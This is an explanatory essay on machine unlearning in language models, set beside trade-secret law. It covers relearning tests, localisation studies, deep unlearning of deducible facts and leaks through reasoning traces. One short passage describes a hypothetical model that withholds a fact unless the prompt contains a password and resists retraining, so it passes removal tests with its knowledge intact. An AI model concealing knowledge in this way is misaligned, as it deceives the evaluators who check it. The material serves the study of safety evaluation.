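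For each subject they drew a graph that links people, places and things that appear together in the source texts. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 of these entities and the senators' graph has 1,550. They then scored each question or statement they put to a model by the entities it names:

score = Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n)

where freq(n) is how often the prompt names entity n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central figure. Naming Harry once adds 1 to the score, while naming someone two links away from any central figure adds about 0.72.

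Before unlearning, the models recalled more about prompts with high scores. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shah and colleagues then compared two unlearning methods:

- WHP, named after a 2023 paper called *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrains the model to continue the target text with generic wording. The correlation weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33 but stayed positive.
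- GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The correlation turned negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, for every model on both subjects.

Under gradient ascent, the best-connected facts became the least likely to survive. Shah and colleagues suggest that such a fact relies on parameters that many other facts in the forget set also use, so the algorithm changes those parameters repeatedly. WHP seems to leave the connections in place and cover them with other answers. It also removed much less. On the senators, the largest model's factual recall fell from 55.5 to 50.6 per cent with WHP, and to 29.4 per cent with GA+KL.

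If that explanation is right, legitimate facts that use the same parameters should also be damaged, and gradient ascent would be most dangerous to the knowledge closest to the target. Shah and colleagues did not test this. They measured connections within the knowledge to be forgotten, and checked other knowledge with a general benchmark, whose score is also an average. The models kept 93 to 95 per cent of their original performance on that benchmark.

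To test whether connections cause the difference, the researchers rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities. Raising the score of weakly connected prompts increased factual recall from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 under GA+KL. Lowering the score of well-connected prompts reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12 under WHP but increased it from 0.37 to 0.62 under GA+KL.

These numbers are striking, but the rewrites changed more than the connections. In one, a sentence about Ted Kennedy voting against "the bill" now names the 2003 Medicare act and three senators who supposedly voted with him, including Paul Wellstone, who had died in 2002. Other language models judged how much of each response was factual, so a model could presumably improve its score by repeating true details from a longer prompt. That might explain the rise under WHP, but it would not explain the fall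 under GA+KL, so the change of sign is the more convincing result.

### Facts and reasoning in the weights

Trade secret law assumes that skill and information are different kinds of things, even when a case mixes them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a partial version of that distinction inside a language model.

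The method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply the model's loss rises as its weights move in a given direction. When a model has memorised a passage, small changes to certain weights ruin its recall, so the curvature for that passage is high. But each memorised passage depends on its own directions, which look almost flat when curvature is averaged over millions of tokens because they affect very little of the text. Directions that affect a great deal of text, such as those for grammar, stay curved in the average.

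Merullo and colleagues split a weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in the matrix's inputs, each uᵢ is a direction in its outputs, and Cᵢⱼ is how strongly the matrix maps vⱼ to uᵢ. The researchers estimated the curvature of each piece as λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strong the inputs are along vⱼ and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along uᵢ. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to the feed-forward part of three late layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open model.

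No forget set is involved, although they did use memorised text to choose which layers to edit. The edited model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
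| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Reasoning and recitation are therefore separable to a surprising degree. The edit also reduced recitation of memorised text that was not used to design it. Exact recitation of a separate set of historical quotations fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under BalancedSubnet, a method trained on examples of what to forget.

The edit damages arithmetic, which most people would call a skill. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original model, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation needs specialised directions that little other text uses. Either way, the edit removes what the model rarely uses, which is not the same as removing facts.

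The results for facts showed a similar pattern. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly fell, while accuracy on which chief executive runs which company fell by 78 per cent. A rare medical fact would be at much greater risk than a well-known fact about explosives. The method can't separate hazardous subjects from legitimate ones. It might suit a publisher that wants a model to stop reciting its books, though Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the memories are fully gone.

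### Does it help to know where the target is?

If the target occupied a particular region of the weights, a developer could change only that region. Several unlearning methods try to find such a region first. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three of them on TOFU's invented authors. For each method, they restricted unlearning to the 10% of feed-forward vectors that the method rated most relevant, then to a random 10%. The random selection gave a better overall trade-off between forgetting and retention on both models.

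Perhaps the three methods were simply bad at finding the right place. To remove that possibility, Lee and colleagues put the knowledge somewhere themselves:

1. They trained a model on the authors to be kept, letting all its weights change.
2. They picked a random 10 per cent of the feed-forward vectors and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten.
3. They unlearned those authors by changing either the same 10 per cent or a different random 10 per cent.

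Unlearning in the correct region worked no better than unlearning in a random one. Across four algorithms and two models, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the random region sometimes did better. The wrong region did about as well as the right one even when the model was trained to match the layer outputs of the filtered baseline. There are apparently many ways to stop a network from producing an answer, and most of them don't involve the weights that learned it.

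Researchers see the same thing when they look inside unlearned models. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found vectors that encode particular concepts and showed that existing unlearning methods barely alter them. Destroying the vectors directly did remove the knowledge.

A newer experiment is more favourable to localisation. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

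Boglioni and colleagues then scored how accurately each unlearning method targeted the correct region of weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from that region shows more sign of the method's changes than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the target was email addresses, the best existing method, a variant of negative preference optimisation called SimNPO, scored 0.515. It forgot the addresses well but somewhat harmed general ability. An "oracle" that used simple gradient difference but could change only the correct weights scored 0.915. It forgot the addresses about as well as SimNPO, kept more of the details it was meant to retain, and did less harm to general ability.

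The two studies may not conflict. Lee and colleagues let knowledge about the retained authors spread through all the weights, including the region that later held the target, so confining the update to that region could not protect that knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues stored the forgotten people and the retained people in different weights. If this explains the different results, entanglement would matter more than location, and knowing the location would help only if little else of value is stored there. Lee and colleagues also compared the same algorithm in the right region and a wrong region of equal size, while Boglioni and colleagues compared their oracle with other methods, so some of the oracle's advantage might come from changing fewer weights.

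Even LACUNA makes the task easier than a real request would be. Someone who asks a company to delete a phone number expects it to keep everyone else's. In early trials, some methods forgot poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of information, so the main tests always use two types. For example, a model might have to forget some people's email addresses and keep other people's phone numbers. With one of the methods, AlphaEdit, pushing the model harder to forget reduced its knowledge of both sets almost equally.

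### How much integration is too much?

The Restatement's rule about close integration is also a matter of degree, since it depends on whether the employee could still get suitable work. The employer does not have to show that the secret can be separated from the employee's other knowledge without any loss, so the employee may have to accept some.

An average MMLU score is poor evidence of how much other knowledge is damaged, because the trade secret rule concerns the employee's own line of work. It would not have helped Dynamics Research to show that Bicknell could still work in an unrelated field. The equivalent test for a model is whether specialists in subjects near the target can still use it. Yi-34B fails this test in virology, where its answers are no better than guesses. Zephyr comes much closer to passing after unlearning school economics, because it lost only four points in econometrics.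 A developer would have to choose these neighbouring subjects before unlearning and report each one separately, as Li and colleagues did.

A judge can't change how an employee learned a trade. In *Holloway*, Cross J could ask whether the printer was able to separate one feature of the plant from his general knowledge of flock printing, but not have him learn flock printing again in a different way. Wybitul and colleagues came close to doing this with models. They trained six on the same biology and chemistry but in different ways, and the damage to other knowledge from removing the biology varied fourfold under two of the three methods. A developer who trains a model in the ordinary way and then finds that removing hazardous material has also removed virology can't attribute all of the loss to the nature of the subject.

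## What does relearning show about what was removed?

An unlearned model that no longer shows the target knowledge in its answers may still have it in its weights. Testers can check for this by training the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and then asking it about others. If it now answers correctly, and nobody could have worked out those answers from the retaught facts, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

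Suppose a developer makes a model forget a thousand unrelated dates. A tester reteaches it 800 of them, and the model then gives the right year for most of the other 200. It couldn't have worked those out from the 800, since knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help to date King Juan Carlos's accession. Unlearning must have left the dates in the model and given it a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly, which the retraining removed.

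### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this reasoning into a test that later researchers have adopted. They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should give no clue as to which year the model originally learned. In symbols,

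I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another, and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
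2. They unlearn both groups.
3. They train the unlearned model on T.
4. They test it on V.

The test depends on the facts in T and V being independent. If T contained a novelist's year of birth and a question in V was how old she was in 1950, a correct answer would only show that the model can subtract. Independence also lets testers reteach many facts without revealing the answers to the rest. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. Earlier relearning tests used overlapping facts, so testers could reteach only a few examples before they risked revealing the answers to the test questions.

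There were four sets of facts:

- **Years** has major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- **MMLU**, the broad academic test, supplied ten groups of subjects with little in common. Four groups made up T, one was V, and the other five were knowledge to be kept.
- **WMDP-Deduped** has 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger took out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
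- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model knew these, so the researchers had to teach them first.

They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open model: gradient difference, RMU, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. They used ordinary prose to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to test the model, since a model that has forgotten a fact should fail in either format. For the main comparison, they kept only versions that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained knowledge.

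Every method failed on the first three sets, which cover facts from the model's original training. After training on T, the unlearned models were at least 88 per cent as accurate on V as the original model given the same training. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, Roger concludes that current techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

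To test whether the protective term in these methods had held the unlearning back, Deeb and Roger made RMU harsher on the Years set until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 per cent. Relearning still recovered the dates. The model was by then useless for ordinary purposes but still had most of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

Random Birthdays was the exception. RMU failed there too, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the models recovered less than 35 per cent of their original accuracy. An early draft had reported failure on this dataset because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led the researchers to the mistake, and correcting it reversed the result for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short second round of training are less deeply embedded and easier to remove, but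 they have only one such dataset and leave the question open. TOFU's fictitious writers enter a model in the same way, so success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge learned in a model's main training.

They also checked that the test can detect facts known to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The unlearning therefore left the weights changed in the first step untouched. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other people's stayed at 82 per cent. After training on T, accuracy on V returned to 83 per cent.

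### How much came back?

Take a multiple-choice test with four options, so that guessing scores 25 per cent. Say the original model gets 70 per cent on V, unlearning brings it down to 25, and relearning on T brings it back to 65. (These scores are invented.) The model originally stood 45 points above chance and has regained 40 of them:

(65 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 89 per cent recovered

Deeb and Roger's 88 per cent is a simpler ratio, the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original's. On that measure the example gives 65/70, or 93 per cent. This makes recovery look larger because it includes lucky guesses, so a model that had lost everything would still score 25/70, or 36 per cent. If the original's accuracy were 70 per cent, a ratio of 88 per cent would mean that the unlearned model got 61.6 per cent right and had recovered 81 per cent of the original's lead over chance, which is still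 most of the knowledge.

The same correction makes the result for the birthdays look better. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a ratio of 35 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 35 per cent, ten points above guessing. With 157 questions in V and two runs, each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, so little knowledge of the birthdays can have remained.

Chance is the right floor only if training on T teaches a model nothing about V. To check that, testers need a filtered baseline that never learned either group, and they have to give it the same training on T. If the baseline improves on V, the facts were not independent after all, or the training taught some useful trick for that kind of question. The baseline's score should then replace chance in the formula. The result can change completely, even though the unlearned model scores 65 per cent every time:

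| Baseline's score on V after training on T | Share of the lost knowledge recovered |
|---|---|
| 25% | 89% |
| 45% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 65% | 0% |

In the last row the unlearned model does only as well as one that never knew the facts, so relearning has revealed nothing hidden.

Deeb and Roger had such a baseline for the birthdays, because any model they hadn't taught those birthdays would do. Training it on T raised its accuracy on V to at most 31.2 per cent. For the other three datasets, they had to assume that the facts were independent of each other, which is more plausible for dates than for questions about computer security.

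### A baseline that does not recover

Image classifiers allow the cleanest comparison with a baseline because they are small enough to retrain from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues, who proposed weight divergence regularisation, made a network that sorts photographs into ten classes forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They then trained it further on the retain set alone, which contained none of those pictures.

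Several methods had brought accuracy on those pictures down to about 50 per cent, and the further training raised it back to nearly 100. A network trained from scratch without the pictures also labelled slightly under half of them correctly, but the same further training did not improve its accuracy. The unlearned networks' ability to label the additional pictures correctly must therefore have come from their first training.

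Guessing at random among ten classes would score 10 per cent. The baseline scored much higher because it had learned from other pictures what aeroplanes look like, so anyone who compared results with chance would have mistaken general skill for a failure of unlearning. The test was useless for typical pictures because the baseline recognised nearly all of them without having seen them.

Siddiqui and colleagues also repeated the further training with new pictures instead of the retain set. The model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures still recovered, though somewhat less strongly. Developers routinely train models further for harmless reasons, so they could accidentally undo their own unlearning.

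Moving the weights far from their original values made the unlearned knowledge much harder to recover, even when compared with a proper baseline, but it also reduced the model's general ability.

### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation because they reflect what many texts have in common. Many minor directions carry what is particular to each text. When Xiao and colleagues unlearned a subject from Llama 3.1 8B, most of the change was along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

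With a simplified, linear model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · t)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t the number of training steps, and c a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has a hundred times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 95 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed about 3 per cent along the second. Any text on the subject pushes the model back along the dominant directions, so a tester can restore them without having the particular facts. This also accounts for Deeb and Roger's result, in which T brought back V.

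To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues subtract the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget term, which pushes the change into the minor directions. They call this minor component unlearning and added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the feed-forward layers' outputs as different as possible from the originals. They also combined it with CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique for filtering out the parts of the update that are common to many texts.

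They measured the result with Deeb and Roger's test. Each cell below shows accuracy on V after unlearning and after relearning, with the share recovered in brackets. That share is calculated from chance, as in the invented example. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biosecurity and 68.4 on Years.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 (91%) | 26.7 → 49.8 (64%) | 33.0 → 64.3 (91%) |
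| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 (94%) | 29.9 → 58.8 (87%) | 27.0 → 51.5 (61%) |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 (37%) | 22.1 → 29.7 (12%) | 32.7 → 39.4 (33%) |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 (20%) | 22.8 → 26.4 (4%) | 25.9 → 30.9 (14%) |

The bottom row shows a large improvement on Deeb and Roger's 2024 results, with little loss of general ability. The model's MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original's 65.1, whereas RMU alone lowered it to between 45 and 57.

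CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding minor component unlearning to plain RMU reduced the relearned cybersecurity score only from 54.6 to 53.9, but adding it to CIR made a real difference. In a control experiment that supports the explanation, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, and the relearned score was 37.6, about the same as with CIR alone.

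They also report the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which makes the new method look slightly better than it is. On cybersecurity it reduced the gap from 17 points to under 6, but about half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning. CIR's score of 20.2 per cent before relearning is also a little suspicious, since a model that does worse than guessing may still contain the knowledge needed to avoid the correct answers.

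Xiao and colleagues found similar gains in two other model families, Gemma and Qwen, but had no filtered baseline for comparison. They leave open whether the method would withstand tests other than relearning.

### News articles

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for forgotten knowledge inside the model before they tried relearning. They trained a small decoder to turn the activations of a single layer into text, using 80 per cent of the forget questions, and tested it on the rest. One question, from MUSE's collection of BBC news, was in what year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), the model answered 2004. The decoder attached three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

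Their own method, PARS, trains such decoders during unlearning and penalises the model for whatever the decoders can recover. To test PARS, they briefly retrained each unlearned model on a small part of the forget set, then measured how closely it could reproduce the articles and how well it answered questions about them. SAM, in the table, is a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Method | Recitation, before → after relearning | Knowledge, before → after relearning |
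|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS held up best. Its recitation score after relearning was about 35 per cent below SAM's, and its knowledge score about 10 per cent below. (The paper's text gives these reductions as 61 and 19 per cent, which do not match its table.)

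These figures reflect both recovered knowledge and new learning. After relearning, the gradient difference model reproduced the articles better than the original model had, which hidden knowledge alone can't explain. The retraining examples came from the same forget set used for scoring, and nobody checked that facts from the same news stories were independent of one another.

A model that never trained on the forgotten articles would be a useful baseline here too. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that such a model scores 20.4 for recitation and 32.4 for knowledge, though without any relearning. Compared with those scores, PARS had left some knowledge in place before relearning began, and NPO's near-zero recitation was lower than it should have been.

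On TOFU's invented authors, PARS leaked less than NPO before relearning, scoring 13.0 against 18.6 (lower is better), but both scored 20.4 afterwards.

### A method that forgets just enough

BLADE, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' own method, beat its competitors on most standard benchmarks. It repeatedly repairs any damage to retained knowledge and then takes a small step towards forgetting. Its forget term makes the model less certain about each token in the forget set and stops once the uncertainty reaches 70 per cent of its maximum. BLADE also did well against reworded questions and prompts designed to get round the unlearning.

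BLADE lost much of its advantage when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set. They think the method moves the weights just far enough to hide the target, which fits what Siddiqui and colleagues found about distance. BLADE makes this change by adding a small set of adjustable weights, about 0.2 per cent of the total in a model with 7 billion parameters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer can therefore restore the old model by switching off the added weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a convenience, and it is one, but it also means that the original weights still contain the knowledge.

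The unlearned model also gave the correct answers an unnaturally low probability. On TOFU's largest forget set, the average was about 1 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a baseline that had never been trained on that set.

The relearning test doesn't establish how much BLADE had hidden, because the model was retrained on the same facts it was then tested on, and any model would improve after that. The test was also run only once. A fairer test would leave some authors out of the retraining and then question the model about them. It would also retrain TOFU's baseline in the same way.

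### Speed as evidence in court

Judges also draw conclusions from how quickly somebody arrives at a result. In English law, a person who receives information in confidence may not use it as a springboard, meaning a head start over competitors who have to do the work themselves. The term comes from *Terrapin v Builders' Supply* (1959), in which a company that had made portable buildings for another firm began selling a similar design of its own. The judge held that the head start could still be unfair once the product was on sale and open to inspection, because competitors would first have to take it apart and experiment. Similarly, the American Uniform Trade Secrets Act lets a court keep an injunction in force for a reasonable period after a secret becomes public, to remove the commercial advantage that the misappropriation would otherwise give.

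This doctrine mainly concerns the remedy. To apply it, a court has to estimate how many months honest development would have taken, and that estimate is a kind of filtered baseline.

Speed can also be evidence of misuse. In *Diagcor Bioscience v Chan*, which the Hong Kong High Court decided in January 2026, a group of employees left the biotechnology company Diagcor in the summer of 2012. Within two months, their new business was selling its own version of Diagcor's main product, a prenatal test that finds a foetus's sex. They said they had developed it independently, using published scientific articles.

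The court did not believe the defendants. *From trusted staff to rivals* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists three reasons besides the speed: the defendants changed their account of who had developed the test, their validation data had gaps, and they had no proper records of the work. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the judge found it "extremely odd" that the man who supposedly designed the test had kept no research notes.

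The most telling evidence was a genetic marker in the rivals' development files. HRD's *Former employees misused trade secrets and confidential information, court rules* reports that it was identical to one of Diagcor's, including the same two missing letters, which a Diagcor researcher had trimmed to save money. The marker was not in the test the rivals sold, but the judge ruled that its presence in the files could not be a coincidence.

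That trim served much the same purpose as a fact in V. Someone with excellent general skill and many journal articles might well design a working test, but would have no reason to leave out the same two letters. A random birthday is useful to a tester for the same reason, because greater ability does not help a model guess it.

Two months is much weaker evidence by itself, since skilled people work fast. Bicknell's new employer proposed a rival to TIRAS within about five months of his leaving Dynamics Research, and he still won. The court in *Diagcor* considered speed together with access to the secrets, the missing records and the copied marker. It still held that one defendant, a sales executive, was not liable.

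A model's relearning speed has the same ambiguity. If an unlearned model can be retrained on the material of a virology course in a hundred steps, it may have retained the virology or just enough general biology to learn the material quickly. Deeb and Roger object to counting steps for this reason, because without a baseline we can't tell how few steps would suggest that the virology was retained.

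### When nothing comes back

Slow relearning is poor evidence of removal because developers can optimize for it directly. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does this by repeatedly blending the trained weights with random ones, so the model gradually comes to resemble an untrained one. Enough blending would destroy the knowledge, but a method that only made training difficult would also do well on a test of relearning speed. Methods built mainly to resist retraining have a poor record so far. One failed when Deeb and Roger tested it more thoroughly, and another added no protection in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments. Evidence based on speed can be manipulated in trade secret cases too, since a defendant who knows that a quick launch looks bad can wait six months before launching.

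Complete failure to recover V is better evidence, but it isn't proof. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so uncovering T would not help uncover V. Roger describes a worse possibility, in which a model withholds a fact unless the prompt contains a password. If somebody also found a way to make such a model resist retraining, it could pass the test with all of its knowledge intact.

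Looking for the knowledge in the weights would avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues do this for the vectors that encode particular concepts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies unlearning in a two-layer network simple enough for researchers to read what its weights encode, but nobody can yet read a full-sized model this way.

The test also works only for knowledge made up of separate pieces. Deeb and Roger say they could not use it to check whether a model had forgotten how to program, because knowing any half of that skill helps with the other half. They removed the skill-based questions from WMDP for much the same reason. A relearning test can detect that a model still remembers hazardous facts, but it is much less informative about whether the model could carry out a hazardous procedure, which is what worries developers most.

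## Can a model work out what it no longer stores?

Relearning tests use facts like random birthdays because nobody can work out one from another. Most knowledge is more connected, so a model may be able to recover a fact missing from its weights even if nobody retrains it on that fact. It may deduce the fact from others it kept, or it may have pieced it together from scattered hints in its training data. It may also find the missing part in a user's prompt or a web search.

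### Ana is Ben's sister

Suppose a model stores facts about a family in which Clara and David are married and Ana and Ben are their children. The developer removes every trace of "Ana is Ben's sister" from the weights. The model still stores the fact that Clara is the mother of both Ana and Ben, so anyone who asks it about their parents can work out the deleted fact.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough supporting facts to block the deduction. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules, such as "two people with the same mother are siblings". Ω(K∖U, R) is everything that follows from the remaining facts when someone applies the rules as often as possible. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if

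k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

This takes more deletions than one might expect. Removing "Ana's mother is Clara" achieves nothing while the model knows that Clara's child is Ana, and cutting the link through Clara leaves the one through David. If sharing one parent makes two people siblings, the developer could delete all of these:

- Ana is Ben's sister (the target)
- Ben is Ana's brother
- Ana's mother is Clara
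- Clara's child is Ana
- Ana's father is David
- David's child is Ana

The developer wanted to remove one fact but has removed six, and the model can no longer identify Ana's parents. Removing the facts that link Ben to his parents instead would work equally well, so there is no single correct set of facts to remove. Wu and colleagues call a set minimal if restoring any part of it would make the target fact deducible again.

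To measure how many facts must be removed to stop a model from deducing a single one, researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces. They wrote 48 rules about families, trained four models on the facts, and tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Blocking the deduction of a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

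The researchers scored each method on recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept. None of the four methods reached 80 per cent on both. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77 per cent of the other facts when it removed at least 80 per cent of the minimal set. The damage was worst among facts close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships. It could remove a target alone with little damage, so most of this loss came from trying to stop the model from deducing the target.

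A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. A method that removed five of the six facts about Ana would score 0.83, but the model could still infer the answer in one step.

### Facts about real things

The rules in that experiment are exact, but real facts often support each other more loosely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested these looser connections in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a title also used by the later Reisizadeh and colleagues paper. For each of two models, they chose 200 facts the model knew from a database built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts, and a stronger model rated how confidently the unlearned fact could be inferred from those the first model still retained. Taking these inferences into account reduced the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20 per cent in most settings, and by more than 30 per cent in over half.

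For example, one model appeared to have lost the information that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained the information that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. From this, the stronger model inferred that the firm created Brookfield Place. The inference is plausible but not certain, since the firm could have been known for other work for the same owner.

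Wei, Niu and colleagues also found that when a method left the unrelated facts around a target intact, it usually left the supporting facts intact too. One would expect this if unlearning affects the facts around a target as a group and can't single out those that support an inference.

A more recent method, from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), searches a model for chains of facts that lead to the target, such as the links from Ron Weasley to his father Arthur and from Arthur to Ron's sister Ginny. It then computes a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every chain it found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete facts in which the model has less confidence.

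They tested this on the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting chains. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, scored from 0 to 100. "Chains weakened" measures how much unlearning reduced the model's confidence in the supporting chains, and "nearby answers unchanged" covers facts close to the target that don't support it.

| Model and facts removed | Chains weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
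|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 0 | 100 | 90.0 |
| Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 96.3 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, none | 0 | 100 | 81.4 |
| Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Removing every supporting fact severely damaged Gemma, yet its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 76.0 to 73.8. A model that had lost all ability to reason would be unlikely to score that high, so Gemma may have lost the ability to give answers in the form the other tests required. The minimum cut avoided the severe damage to Gemma but left many of the chains usable. On Qwen, it did only slightly less damage than removing every supporting fact.

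The minimum cut also worked less well as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for weakening the chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The cut can only break chains that the search has found, and Wang, Niu and colleagues suspect that their search missed more of them for the additional targets. Two hundred facts about a series of novels is also very little to remove compared with a branch of virology.

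### Does the model make the deduction itself?

In the tests on real facts and on Harry Potter, the researchers looked at what somebody could infer from the facts that remained. A user can often make the final inference without help, as with Ana and Ben. But a model that makes it unprompted is a bigger problem, because it may reveal the fact to people who were not looking for it.

Models are bad at working out an answer from facts they know when they have to respond at once. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) first checked that a model knew two facts, such as who directed *Jaws* and when that person was born. They then switched off the model's reasoning and asked what year the director of *Jaws* was born. Three leading open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, got 37 to 64 per cent of these two-fact questions right. When a question needed four or more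 facts, they got at most 12 per cent right.

The same models answered every two-fact question correctly when the prompt stated the facts, even though the researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in irrelevant facts. So the models' difficulty was in combining facts from memory.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which probably removes much of the difficulty. Once it has written that Ana's mother is Clara and that Ben's mother is Clara, both facts are in the text it is working from. Detkov and colleagues did not test models with reasoning switched on, but if the explanation is right, a fact that seems gone when a model answers immediately could return when the same model reasons first.

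Some evidence suggests that knowledge leaks through these written steps. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the unlearning method RMU to DeepSeek reasoning models. RMU seemed to work when judged by the models' final answers to WMDP's questions on hazardous subjects. But in 19.7 per cent of one model's reasoning traces, another AI model found content that unlearning should have prevented. Forcing the model to begin with an empty trace did not solve the problem.

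The 19.7 per cent covers everything from a related fact to an argument for the correct answer, so it is not the share of answers that a user could have recovered. It also cannot distinguish knowledge the model reconstructed from knowledge it never lost. *REDaCT* (2026) avoids having to make this distinction by using a broader definition of success for reasoning models, under which the forgotten information should not appear in the reasoning trace either directly or through indirect reconstruction.

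Indirect questions have the same ambiguity. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, mention a model that could not give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in. They wrote questions in six logical forms and compared each model's accuracy before and after unlearning. On Llama 3.1 8B, negative preference optimisation (NPO) cut accuracy by 72 per cent on direct questions and 61 per cent on simple chains of reasoning like the one about the continent. It cut accuracy by only 31 per cent on questions that require ruling out alternatives. Another method made the model 44 per cent more accurate than before on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

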